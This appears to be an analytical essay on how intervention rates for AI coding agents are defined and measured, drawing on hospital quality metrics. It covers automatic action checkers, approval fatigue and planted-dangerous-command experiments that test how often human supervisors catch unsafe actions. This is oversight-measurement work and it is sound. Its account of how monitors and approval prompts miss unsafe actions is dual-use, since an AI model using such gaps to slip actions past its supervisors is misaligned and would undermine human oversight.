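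Many hospitals, for example, have a rapid response team, often a doctor and a nurse from intensive care, whom ward staff can call to a deteriorating patient. At the Austin Hospital in Melbourne, any member of staff can call the team if a patient's heart rate drops below 40 or rises above 130, if other vital signs cross similar limits, or if they are simply worried about the patient. Each call is an intervention, and hospitals report the number of calls per 1,000 admissions. A cardiac arrest on the ward roughly corresponds to an escaped action, because many patients show warning signs for hours beforehand.

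Jones, Bellomo and colleagues (2005), in *Long term effect of a medical emergency team on cardiac arrests*, followed the Austin for nearly six years. Arrests fell from 4.06 per 1,000 admissions before the hospital had a team to 1.90 in the four years after it introduced one. Years with more calls to the team had fewer arrests, and a line fitted to the yearly figures implied one fewer arrest for every 17 extra calls. But the study covered one hospital and had no comparison group, and arrests had already fallen to 2.45 per 1,000 during a year of staff training before the team started work. With so few yearly figures, the study also can't separate the effect of the calls from the effects of other improvements over the same years.

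A randomised trial, the MERIT study, was less encouraging. Of 23 Australian hospitals, 12 introduced a medical emergency team and 11 carried on as before. The outcome combined cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care. *Six year audit of cardiac arrests and medical emergency team calls* gives its rate as 5.31 per 1,000 admissions in hospitals with the new team and 5.86 in the others, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.64).

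One possible reason is that staff seldom used the team. AHRQ PSNet's *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events* (2010), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, notes that staff did not call the team for most of the patients who later had an arrest. Jones and colleagues add that the trial hospitals averaged 8.3 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, a fifth of the Austin's rate by then. If so, the trial mostly tested the effect of having a team but not calling it.

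Chen, Bellomo and colleagues (2009), in *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events*, reanalyzed data from all 23 hospitals, covering 741,744 patients. Where a larger share of emergency calls came early, there were fewer cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths. Part of this may be arithmetic, because a call to an arrest adds to the total number of calls but not to the early ones, so more arrests mean a smaller early share.

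The clearest illustration comes from two sites of one Dutch hospital, which introduced the same system in 2008. So, Te Velde and colleagues (2011), in *Does implementing a rapid response system decrease the number of in-hospital cardiac arrests?*, give the figures per 1,000 discharged patients:

| Site | Calls in 2010 | Arrests in 2007 | Arrests in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dordrecht | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
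| Zwijndrecht | 10.9 | 2.6 | 0.6 |

Someone who knew only the call rates and assumed that fewer calls meant better care would have picked Dordrecht, which had more than twice as many arrests as Zwijndrecht. Two sites are weak evidence, and Zwijndrecht may have had an unusually bad 2007, but its higher call rate clearly wasn't a sign of danger.

Later reviews provide stronger evidence that the teams help than that more calls help. Maharaj, Raffaele and Wendon (2015), in *Rapid response systems*, pooled 29 studies and found that introducing a team was associated with 35% fewer arrests and 13% fewer deaths among adult patients. Call rates ranged from under 5 to more than 50 per 1,000 admissions, but hospitals with more calls did not have significantly larger reductions in deaths (p = 0.112). The analysis may have been too small to detect an effect, and it examined deaths, while most claims about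 call rates concern arrests. Maharaj and colleagues also warn that if the criteria for calling are too sensitive, staff may tire of the system and patients gain nothing. In the terms used for agents, the extra calls would then raise $f$ without changing $c$.

More recent evidence hasn't settled the matter. In *Medical Emergency Systems/ Rapid Response Teams for adult in-hospital patients*, a draft review for an international resuscitation committee, Allan, Yeung and colleagues (2024) found that arrests fell significantly in 39 of 56 observational studies but in none of three randomised trials. One of those trials appears to be MERIT. They still conclude that systems with more calls work better, but they rate the certainty of the evidence as low or very low. *Effect of introduction of a rapid response system*, a 20-year study of a children's hospital, found lower mortality when the call rate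 was higher, but the call rate accounted for only 22% of the variation.

Rapid response teams also issue more orders not to resuscitate, which can lower the arrest count without preventing deaths, because a patient who dies under such an order may never be counted. Chen, Ou and colleagues (2014) argue in *Cardiopulmonary arrest and mortality trends* that if this explained the drop in arrests, total deaths should not fall. As the teams spread through 82 hospitals in New South Wales over eight years, arrests fell by 52% and deaths from all causes fell by 23%. This is a fair answer, although other improvements in care over the same period could have lowered both.

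So extra calls could plausibly prevent cardiac arrests, but this has not been established. There is a much stronger case against treating a low call rate as good news, because it can come from healthy patients or from staff who don't call. Hospital incident reporting rates are ambiguous in the same way. With rapid response teams, researchers could at least compare the calls with the arrests, which hospitals count separately. Few agent deployments have an equivalent record of what the supervisors missed.

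### Whether stepping in helps

A supervisor can spot a real problem and make it worse, or interrupt an agent that was doing well and cause it to do worse. The discussion so far has left out these harms by counting justified stops as successes and mistaken ones as wasted time.

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when the supervisor is a model. They ran agents on the same tasks with and without a critic, a small language model trained to predict whether a run would fail. When the critic predicted failure, it either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. These interventions turned some failures into successes, but they also caused some runs to fail that would otherwise have succeeded.

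Let $p$ be the share of tasks that the agent fails when left alone. Let $g$ be the recovery rate, the share of those failures that the critic turns into successes. (The paper calls this $r$, which here already means the intervention rate.) Let $d$ be the disruption rate, the share of would-be successes that the critic turns into failures. The critic gains $pg$ and loses $(1-p)d$, so the success rate changes by:

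$$\Delta = pg - (1-p)d$$

This is positive when $p(g+d) > d$, or in other words when:

$$p > \frac{d}{g+d}$$

In a 50-task pilot in a simulated household, an agent built on the small model Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time by itself. The critic recovered 12% of its failures and disrupted 56% of its successes, which put the threshold at 0.56/0.68, or 82%. The agent failed more often than that, so the critic should have helped. It did help slightly in the full run of 202 tasks, where the best statistically significant gain was 2.8 percentage points, from 5.8% success to 8.6%.

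The critic did not help agents that were already doing reasonably well. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, three models succeeded between 57% and 70% of the time by themselves, and no version of the critic improved on any of them. MiniMax-M2.1 was the worst affected, falling from 64% to 38% when the critic undid its actions. This happened even though the critic, given one case headed for failure and one headed for success, could tell which was which about 94% of the time.

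The harm seems to have come mainly from the interruption itself. Qwen-3-8B answered 57% of the questions correctly without interruptions, 51% when the critic interrupted it, and 49% when it was interrupted just as often but at random. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, when an agent that already had the right answer often dropped it and tried something else.

These results don't transfer directly to human supervisors. A person who stops an agent can usually tell it what is wrong, while the critic gave only a generic warning or a second try. When Vasudev and colleagues had the agent's own model write a more specific explanation, Qwen-3-8B did somewhat better than with the generic warning and MiniMax-M2.1 did much worse. Stronger models may also take correction better than these did. The experiment also measured whether agents finished their tasks, not whether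 they did anything dangerous. Stopping an agent from deleting the wrong database is worthwhile even if the agent then fails its task. The inequality is most relevant to the many interventions that people make to improve the work, where it implies that supervisors have to be more careful about stepping in as agents get better.

Wu and colleagues found something similar on 145 coding and research tasks, with a language model playing the human. When the simulated human volunteered information early, as well as answering questions, it and the agent solved 27 tasks they had failed before and failed 13 they had previously solved. The new failures came from input that was premature, redundant or distracting. The interventions helped overall, but they did harm on about one task for every two where they helped.

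Their data also show that the amount of intervention reveals little about its value. Across thirty combinations of model and type of work, the human's share of the steps ranged from 10.9% to 93.7%, and the success rate was zero at both ends. At the low end, the agent usually delivered a finished research proposal without consulting its partner enough, and none was good enough to pass. How the human behaved mattered far more. In bargaining tasks, changing the simulated human's personality moved the success rate by 63 percentage points, but the human's share of the steps by no more than about four.

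Mistaken stops can also cause harm. A supervisor who halts an agent halfway through moving customer records may leave some records in both places and others in neither. Deployment A has 98 mistaken stops per 10,000 actions. If one in ten of them caused harm, there would be about ten harmful outcomes on top of the 40 escaped actions. Those ten stops would appear in the log as interventions, alongside the 160 that stopped something unsafe.

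## Defining the event and the exposure

The formula for $r$ assumed that supervisors only stop actions and that they have a chance to stop every one. Real logs contain several other kinds of human act, and agents carry out many actions that nobody has a chance to stop. Two companies can therefore report very different intervention rates for the same agent because they count different events or divide by different totals.

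### Which acts to count

| Event | What happens | What counting it does to the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Denied prompt | The user refuses one action that the agent asks to take | Raises the rate only where the product asks for approval |
| Rejected plan | The user sends back a proposed course of action before the work starts | Adds many disagreements about approach; one rejection may cover dozens of actions |
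| Interruption | The user stops the agent while it is working | Adds stops for slowness and changes of mind, and more of them where people watch closely |
| Correction | The user waits for the agent to finish and then asks for changes | Can raise the rate about tenfold |
| Rollback | The user undoes something the agent did | Raises the rate more the longer one keeps counting |
| Takeover | A human does some of the work instead | Adds little if each takeover counts once, and a lot if each human step counts |
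| Agent's question | The agent stops to ask the user something | Makes an agent that checks when unsure look worse |
| Automatic block | A checking program refuses an action | Makes a deployment with a strict checker look worse |

The intervention rate depends most on whether corrections count. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they let it finish, then used their next message to correct it, reject the work or report that it had failed. Counting both gives 50.2%, about eleven times the rate for interruptions alone. A language model classified the messages, so the exact share is uncertain, but classification errors are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

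Many interventions are routine corrections. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents and found that the most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), followed by a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) and changing more than the developer had requested (51%). Changing too much can be a safety problem, since an agent that edits files nobody mentioned may break something, but an overcomplicated approach usually just wastes time. A rate that includes every correction will mostly measure how well the agent and its user understand each other.

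The types also overlap. In 14.7% of the interrupted turns that Baumann and colleagues examined, the agent's last step was to present a finished plan for approval, although such steps make up only 0.1% of all the agents' steps. These users were in effect rejecting a plan by interrupting, so adding up interruptions and rejected plans from separate logs may count the same act twice.

A takeover can last many steps, and Guo and colleagues count each unbroken run of human steps as one intervention. One of their measures divides the number of these runs by the total number of steps in the task, and another divides human steps by agent steps. A user who takes over for the last ten steps of a thirty-step task scores 1/30, or 3%, on the first measure and 10/20, or 50%, on the second. However, the paper's table describes the second measure as the percentage of all actions that humans took, which would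 be 10/30, or 33%. Guo and colleagues also calculate how often the agent acts again after a takeover, which helps distinguish quick corrections from cases where the user gives up on the agent.

In customer service, the usual event is a handoff. AWS's *AI agent metrics*, part of the documentation for Amazon's call-centre software, defines the handoff rate as the percentage of contacts in which an AI agent's conversation went on to human staff or additional support. Some handoffs happen because the agent was failing, and others because it correctly followed company policy, such as a rule that reserves large refunds for staff.

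Studies must also decide how to count comments that arrive together. Suppose a programmer reviews an agent's work and leaves six comments, and the agent deals with them all in one session. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) would count one intervention, because it merges all the comments that precede the same agent session. It also counts only comments that mention the agent by name. Both choices are sensible, but a study that counted every comment would report six interventions.

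Some deployments use an automatic checker, usually a second AI model, to review an agent's actions before they run. The checker's blocks are not interventions as defined here, because no human acts. But they take the place of interventions, so a company that installs a checker will see its human intervention rate fall. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without asking permission. The other 720 needed review. Under manual approval, each would have interrupted a user, but the checker approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way forward after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

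For the same agent doing the same work, OpenAI could truthfully report the checker's denials as 0.97% of reviewed actions or 0.07% of all actions, and the stops that reached a user as 0.03% of all actions. The highest figure is over thirty times the lowest.

Even a denied prompt may not mean that a user refused. According to Anthropic's documentation for monitoring Claude Code, the log gives a source for each permission decision, which may be a user who answered "No", a user who dismissed the prompt without answering, a rule in the settings or a script that the customer installed. Before version 2.1.216, the log also recorded some technical failures of the prompt as user refusals. A company that updated the software could therefore have seen recorded refusals fall without any change in the agent or its users.

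Saved rules can also distort counts of human intervention. If a user has set a rule that always forbids a certain command, the log of an ordinary interactive session attributes each later refusal to the settings, while the log of an automated session attributes it to the user. One human decision could therefore appear in an automated session's log as a hundred refusals by the user.

### What Anthropic found in its own data

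Anthropic's February 2026 study gives the fullest public account of how people intervene, and its results depend heavily on how it defines the event and the exposure. For Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions. For the public API, which other companies use to build agents on Anthropic's models, it could see only individual tool calls, such as a search or a command. It sampled 998,481 of these calls and could not tell which ones belonged to the same session.

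In Claude Code, users interrupted mainly to provide missing context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow or excessive (17%). Others wanted to take the next step themselves, for example by testing the result (7%), or had changed the requirements (5%). The reasons Anthropic lists cover about two thirds of the interruptions. None is specifically about danger, although some corrections may well have prevented harm.

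The agent also stopped on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Other reasons were to gather test results or diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for passwords or access (12%) and seek approval before an action (11%). It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic regards such questions as a form of oversight and trains its models to ask them. If they are, counting them as interventions makes a safety feature look like a fault.

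Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it. Baumann and colleagues found the reverse, with questions in about 3% of turns and interruptions in 4.5%. The two studies covered different users, but Baumann and colleagues also seem to have counted only questions the agent asked through Claude Code's built-in question tool. That count would miss questions the agent asked in plain text at the end of its turn, which a classifier that reads the conversation would pick up.

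The choice of event also determines whether experienced users appear to intervene more or less than beginners. Experienced users interrupt in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for beginners, so counting only interruptions would show them intervening nearly twice as much. But they also run about twice as large a share of their sessions with full automatic approval. Because they see fewer prompts as a result, counting only denied prompts would probably show them intervening less.

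Dividing by turns also causes problems because turns vary in length. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn. If experienced users' turns were on average twice as long as beginners' turns, experienced users would interrupt slightly less often than beginners per minute of running time, even though they interrupt in 9% of turns.

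The fall in interventions among Anthropic's own staff, from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, has the same weakness, because shorter sessions would lower the figure even if nothing else changed. Longer sessions would mean the real improvement was greater. The article doesn't define an intervention for this figure either. Staff could have stopped checking, but the rise in their success rate over the same months makes that less likely. Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so that rise is only supporting evidence.

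On the public API, Anthropic estimated that a human was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Overall, 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. The human involvement figures are upper limits, because manual checks showed that the model sometimes classified calls as involving a human when they didn't.

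These figures are also shares of calls, so busy deployments count for more. Imagine nine companies whose agents each make 100 calls with no human involved, and a tenth whose agent makes 2,700 calls, all under human supervision. A human is involved in 75% of the calls but in only 10% of the deployments. A regulator who wants to know how many companies supervise their agents would need the 10% figure.

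Anthropic lists further limits. The data come from one provider and mostly concern software, where people can test results fairly easily. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying conversations, so they relied on the model's classifications. They also couldn't see checks that customers made after the agent finished. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so the group being averaged changed during the measurement period.

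### One product, several rates

In August 2026, Anthropic published a second set of figures in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Users rejected 3% of permission prompts and 39% of plans. Both rates measure how often users of the same product rejected a proposal from the agent, but the second is thirteen times the first.

Users reject plans more often than permission prompts partly because most prompts concern safe, routine commands, while a plan contains many decisions they might disagree with. Anthropic also suspects that many users approve prompts by reflex, and its experiment with planted dangerous commands supports that. A combined rate would depend mainly on how often the agent makes plans. At these rates, a team that faced 1,000 prompts and 100 plans would reject 30 prompts and 39 plans, or 6.3% of all requests, while a team whose agent never made plans would reject 3%.

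Users also decide which actions produce a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without asking. Some of these rules allow any shell command, and many more allow anything that runs through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly the same in practice. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. In total, 62% of users had turned off some prompts by writing a rule, bypassing permissions altogether, or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands.

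A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts bypassed entirely. These sessions have no prompts to deny, so they don't affect the 3%, but they would count as zeros in a rate per session. If users denied 60 prompts over 75 sessions with prompts, the rate would be 0.8 per session. Adding 25 bypassed sessions would lower it to 0.6, which looks better only because those sessions had less supervision.

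On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, in place of the manual approval described earlier. In auto mode, a checker reviews actions and the user sees far fewer prompts, though prompts return if the checker blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Denied prompts per session will almost certainly fall after that date, much as Apple's reported disengagements fell when it changed what it counted.

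Cursor, another coding tool, introduced a similar checker but reports its results in different units. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that the checker reviews only a small share of all actions and blocks around 4% of those it reviews. They also report that users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats, and that some business customers previously saw roughly 40% of actions blocked.

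It is tempting to conclude that interruptions fell from 40% to 7%, but the first number is a share of actions and the second is a share of chats. A chat counts as interrupted if any of its actions leads to an interruption, so long chats are much more likely to count. If each action has an independent chance $q$ of causing an interruption, the share of chats with at least one, among chats of $k$ actions, is:

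$$1-(1-q)^k$$

With $q$ at 0.1%, about 1% of ten-action chats would have an interruption, compared with 7% of seventy-action chats and 39% of five-hundred-action chats, even though the chance of interruption per action is the same. Real interruptions probably cluster in difficult chats, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it shows why Cursor's 7% can't be compared with Claude Code's 3% either. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses Claude Code, about 10% of sessions include a block by the checker. Cursor's 7% can't be compared with that figure because it counts only chats in which the user was interrupted, and agents often work around a block without involving the user.

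The number of interventions per session can change because the amount of work per session changes. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that detects when a coding agent is misbehaving and corrects it automatically. In a live trial, engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session with the system than without it. The agent's running time per session was also 4.3% lower, although that difference could be due to chance. If both differences are real, engineers intervened about as often per hour of running time with the system as without it. The system may still have been useful, because the agent finished sooner. If the trial had counted the system's own corrections as interventions, the total might well have been higher with the system than without it.

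### When routine prompts disappear

Changing an agent's settings can raise one intervention rate and lower another. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and asks its supervisors for approval each time. Of these, 900 are routine, such as reading a file, and the supervisors deny 9. The other 100 are consequential, such as deleting records or sending a payment, and the supervisors deny 10. The company then approves all routine actions in advance, so the agent asks only about the consequential ones.

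| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Actions proposed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Prompts | 1,000 | 100 |
| Routine actions denied | 9 | 0 |
| Consequential actions denied | 10 | 10 |
| Denials per prompt | 1.9% | 10% |
| Denials per action | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Denials per consequential action | 10% | 10% |

The rate per prompt rises more than fivefold and the rate per action falls by almost half, even though the agent has not changed. Someone who saw only the rate per prompt might think the agent had become reckless, while someone who saw only the rate per action might think it had improved.

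The nine routine actions that supervisors used to deny now go ahead. If those denials were mistakes, the new setting saves time and does no harm. If some of the actions were unsafe, the new setting lets them through. The company can't tell which from the rates and would need to review the nine earlier denials. Only the rate per consequential action stays the same, and only if supervisors behave as they did before. They might read more carefully now that they see a tenth as many prompts.

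Hospitals face this problem with urinary catheters, tubes that drain a patient's bladder. A catheter can let in bacteria, so hospitals count the infections. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for intensive care units in India, gives the standard measure as the number of infections per 1,000 catheter-days. A catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day. A ward with more catheters will tend to have more infections, and dividing by catheter-days adjusts for this.

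But removing catheters that patients don't need, which is one of the best ways to prevent these infections, can raise the rate. Suppose a ward has 2,000 catheter-days a year. Half are for very sick patients who need the catheter, and they get 6 infections. The other half are for healthier patients who could manage without one, and they get 2. The rate is 8 infections per 2,000 catheter-days, or 4 per 1,000. If staff remove all the unneeded catheters, infections fall from 8 to 6, but catheter-days fall to 1,000, so the rate rises to 6 per 1,000.

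Removing routine prompts raises the denial rate per prompt for the same reason. The low-risk cases leave the denominator and the high-risk ones stay.

Hospital data show parts of this pattern. In *Successful reduction of urinary catheter placement for correct and incorrect indications*, a prevention programme cut catheter use from 1,898 to 1,269 days per 10,000 bed-days. The average time each remaining catheter stayed in rose from 5.8 to 7.4 days, as one would expect if the programme had removed the shorter and easier cases, although the rise could be chance (P = 0.16). *Reducing urinary catheter use in geriatric patients* describes a similar programme on four German wards, where use fell from 19.1 to 15.2 catheter-days per 100 patient-days. If each day with a catheter remained equally risky, the wards would have had a fifth fewer infections for the same number of patients, with no change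 in the rate per catheter-day.

*Going commando as part of a multifaceted intervention to reduce CAUTIs* reports that the infection rate in a children's intensive care unit rose from 0.5 to 3.3 per 1,000 catheter-days while catheter use fell. Most of this rise seems to reflect a real deterioration, because the average gap between infections shrank from 349 days to 88. Infections became about four times as frequent, but the rate per catheter-day rose more than sixfold. The drop in catheter-days may explain the difference, though both figures are rough because there were so few infections.

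Hospitals address this by also reporting infections per patient-day. *Dropping the urine culture*, for instance, reports 368 infections as both 1.8 per 1,000 catheter-days and 0.29 per 1,000 patient-days. The first rate is more useful for judging how well staff look after catheters, and the second for judging how many patients are harmed. For agents, denials per prompt measure how often supervisors refuse the requests they review, while denials per action measure how often refusals occur relative to all the agent's work, including actions nobody reviewed.

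### Who decides which cases belong

Only the rate per consequential action stayed constant in the example, which makes it attractive for comparisons, but it works only if everyone means the same thing by "consequential". A German study of sepsis shows how badly a comparison can fail when each organisation decides which cases belong in the denominator.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. German hospitals record diagnoses as codes for billing, and officials were considering using these codes to compare how well hospitals treat sepsis. *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* (Schwarzkopf, Rose and colleagues, 2023) tested the codes' accuracy at ten hospitals. Doctors read the full records of 10,334 patients to determine who had severe sepsis, and the researchers compared the results with the codes.

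Only 34.4% of the patients with severe sepsis had a code for it, and the share ranged from 10.7% at one hospital to 58.5% at another. The coded patients were also sicker than the rest, and 41.9% of them died in hospital, compared with 27.8% of all the patients the doctors identified. A hospital that recognises and codes more of its milder cases will therefore appear to have a lower death rate. For example, two hospitals might each treat 100 patients with sepsis, of whom 28 die. If one hospital codes 60 of its patients, including 21 who die, its recorded death rate is 35%. If the other codes only its 20 sickest, including 12 who die, its recorded death rate is 60%.

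The researchers then calculated a death rate for each hospital, adjusted for how ill its patients were, and compared the version based on codes with the version based on the full records. The correlation was 0.09, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship, so a hospital's rate based on codes was almost no use for predicting the one based on the full records.

The low correlation came mainly from the codes' errors in identifying which patients had sepsis. The codes also recorded patients' other illnesses poorly, and the adjustment relies on those records. But when the researchers took the correct list of sepsis patients and used the codes only for the other illnesses, the correlation rose from 0.09 to 0.91. With only ten hospitals, most of them university hospitals, neither correlation is precise. Still, the gap between them is very wide, and the differences in coding are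 large enough to explain it.

The same could happen with agents. Suppose two companies each have 100 consequential actions and deny 10 of them. Both label all the denied actions as consequential, but one labels 80 actions in total and reports a denial rate of 12.5%, while the other labels only the 25 that its supervisors found worrying and reports 40%. Adjusting for the type of task would not help, because the companies are counting different sets of actions. A better definition would use something a computer can check, such as whether an action deletes data, moves money or sends a message outside the company. One program could then apply the same rule to both companies' logs.

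Cases can also be lost before anyone labels them. Baumann and colleagues' data include a session only if the developer saved some work from it to the project, so sessions that a frustrated user abandoned may be absent. The captured sessions had an average success score of 73 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of all sessions had been abandoned and scored zero, the true average would be 66. An intervention rate calculated from the same logs would also miss those sessions, and users may have intervened most in them.

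Claude Code's record of completed tool calls leaves out rejected ones, because they never ran. Dividing rejections by the number of calls in that record therefore overstates the rejection rate. The error is tiny when the true rate is 2%, but for plans, with 39 rejected and 61 accepted, the calculated rate would be 64% instead of 39%.

### How long to keep counting

Denials and interruptions happen immediately, but rollbacks can come days or weeks later, so the rollback rate depends on the observation window, the period over which rollbacks are counted. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes to a customer database, and staff undo 4 of them the same day, 3 more within a week and another 2 within a month. The rollback rate is 4% after a day, 7% after a week and 9% after a month. A company that installed its agent last week can't yet have a monthly figure, and comparing its rate so far with that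 of a company that has used an agent for a year would favour the newer deployment, because some of its rollbacks may not have happened yet.

People can reverse a substantial share of an agent's work after it finishes. Baumann and colleagues found that, before saving their work, developers deleted about 30% of the lines that agents had written. The researchers checked 100 of these deletions by hand, and in 92 cases the code did not come back in any form. A log that ended when the agent finished would have missed these decisions. The study stopped tracking changes when the developer saved the work, so it would miss code that someone removed a week later after finding a fault.

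The window also needs a starting point. The catheter guidelines leave out patients who already had an infection on the day they received the catheter, since the catheter can't have caused it. Similarly, if a programmer fixes a fault that was in the code before the agent touched it, this should not count as correcting the agent.

### Rules for choosing and stating a rate

1. Choose the event to suit the question. To plan staffing, count everything that takes up a person's time, including answers to the agent's questions. To study safety, count only denials, stops and rollbacks of actions that a reviewer judges to have been unsafe, and report the mistaken stops separately.
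2. Give each type of event its own figure before adding any together. Keep the agent's questions and the checker's blocks out of the total for human interventions.
3. State how to treat repeated or overlapping acts. One workable rule is to count all human acts about the same agent action as one event, under the type that came first.
4. Divide by all the actions the agent proposed, including those it could take without asking, and give the rate per prompt next to it. Publish the raw counts so that readers can calculate other rates.
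5. Avoid sessions, chats and turns as the only exposure. If nothing else is available, report how many actions they contain and how long they last.
6. Define categories of action by a rule that a program can apply, and apply the same program to every deployment in the comparison.
7. Report what share of actions and sessions ran without prompts, and whether an automatic checker reviewed them.
8. Follow every action for the same length of time, and leave out actions that are too recent to have had the full period. Include sessions that users abandoned.
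9. Record the dates of any change in software version, default settings or logging, and start a new series when one of them affects the count.

Under these rules, a statement for the worked example above might begin: "In September, the agent proposed 1,000 actions, all of which required approval. Supervisors denied 9 of the 900 routine actions and 10 of the 100 that deleted data or moved money. They undid another 4 within seven days." If October's statement reported that the 900 routine actions had run without prompts, readers could see why the rate per prompt rose to 10%.

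## Measuring how much the supervisors catch

Two companies can count the same types of events, divide by the same measure of exposure and still report different intervention rates because one company's supervisors pay closer attention. Checking for this requires measuring the catch rate $c$ and the false-stop rate $f$ in each deployment. A similar problem is well documented in hospitals' reported rates of blood clots.

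### Blood clots and surveillance bias

After an operation, a clot can form in a deep vein, usually in the leg, and may travel to the lungs and kill the patient. Many clots cause no symptoms, so doctors find them only by scanning. *Surveillance or no surveillance for deep venous thrombosis*, the plan for a study of critically ill patients, cites earlier work in which injured patients had weekly ultrasound scans. Doctors had not suspected 86% of the clots the scans found.

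*Evaluation of surveillance bias* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) examined 954,926 surgical discharges from 2,786 American hospitals and divided the hospitals into four groups by how often they scanned patients for blood clots. The group that scanned least did 32 scans per 1,000 patients and recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000. The group that scanned most did 167 scans per 1,000 and recorded 13.5 clots, even after adjustment for the patients' risk. This is surveillance bias, in which people who look for a problem more often find more cases of it and so appear to perform worse.

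Hospitals with better quality scores also recorded more clots than the lowest-scoring hospitals (6.4 versus 4.8 per 1,000 patients), even though they gave the recommended preventive treatment slightly more often (95.5% versus 93.3%). The scores reflected each hospital's size, accreditations and quality programmes.

The hospitals that scanned most found about one clot for every twelve scans, compared with one for every six at the hospitals that scanned least. This suggests that they scanned more because they were scanning patients with weaker signs of a clot, not simply because they had more patients with clots. Chung, Ju and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of hospital factors associated with hospital postoperative venous thromboembolism imaging*, also found that scanning depended largely on non-clinical factors, such as whether a hospital trained doctors and how likely it was to face malpractice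 claims.

Critics objected that the 2013 study relied on billing records. Ju, Chung and colleagues (2014), in *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates*, therefore used clinical data and more detailed risk adjustment to repeat the analysis at 208 hospitals. The share of patients with a recorded clot within 30 days of surgery rose from 1.13% at the hospitals that scanned least to 1.92% at those that scanned most. That is a rise of 70%, compared with 170% in the billing data, so weaknesses in the billing records may explain part of the original gap. Scanning still had a clear effect, and no other hospital characteristic in the analysis had a significant one.

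The number of blood clots doctors find can depend on how routinely they screen for them. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury* (Mohan, Guru and colleagues, 2026) pools studies of patients with severe brain injuries who received drugs to prevent clots. Doctors found clots in 5.5% of patients when they scanned only those they suspected of having one, 15.1% when they scanned every patient around the seventh day, and 20.7% when they scanned patients twice a week. The two higher figures come from one study each, the first with only 64 patients, and the groups of patients may have differed in other ways.

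Mohan and colleagues add that routine screening finds more clots but does not reduce the number that reach the lungs. Some of the extra clots may therefore matter less than those that cause symptoms. Similarly, closer supervision of an agent could lead to more justified stops, many of them for minor problems.

Surveillance bias can cost a hospital money. The US government cuts payments to hospitals that perform worst on measures of avoidable harm. *Hospital Characteristics Associated With Penalties* (Rajaram, Chung and colleagues, 2015) examines which hospitals were penalised. According to Infection Control Today, the programme penalised 67% of the hospitals with the highest quality score and 13% of those with the lowest. The researchers suggest surveillance bias as one explanation, though the top-scoring hospitals may also treat sicker patients.

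### Anthropic's planted commands

A company has no simple count that shows how carefully its supervisors read, but it can show them something dangerous and see whether they stop it. Anthropic published an experiment of this kind in its August 2026 article on auto mode.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

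Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The margin of sampling error is about two percentage points either way. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did equally well in long and short sessions.

Fatigue is a plausible reason for the fall from 17% to 5%. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software workers handle permission requests, notes that research on browser warnings has found that people pay less attention to a warning they have seen many times. But the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved everything quickly from the start. If so, part of the fall comes from a change in which testers were still being counted, and an individual's attention may decline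 less steeply than the overall rate.

The testers also had less reason to be careful than programmers working on their own projects, because none of their files were at risk and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care, and real unsafe actions are often less obvious than a clearly dangerous command. The catch rate in ordinary use could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

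Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because the same article uses it to justify replacing manual approval with the company's own checker. An outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which reduces that concern, but the article gives no examples of the planted commands, so readers can't judge how dangerous they looked. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, found the point about approval fatigue convincing but wanted more independent confirmation of the article's separate claim about the checker's resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

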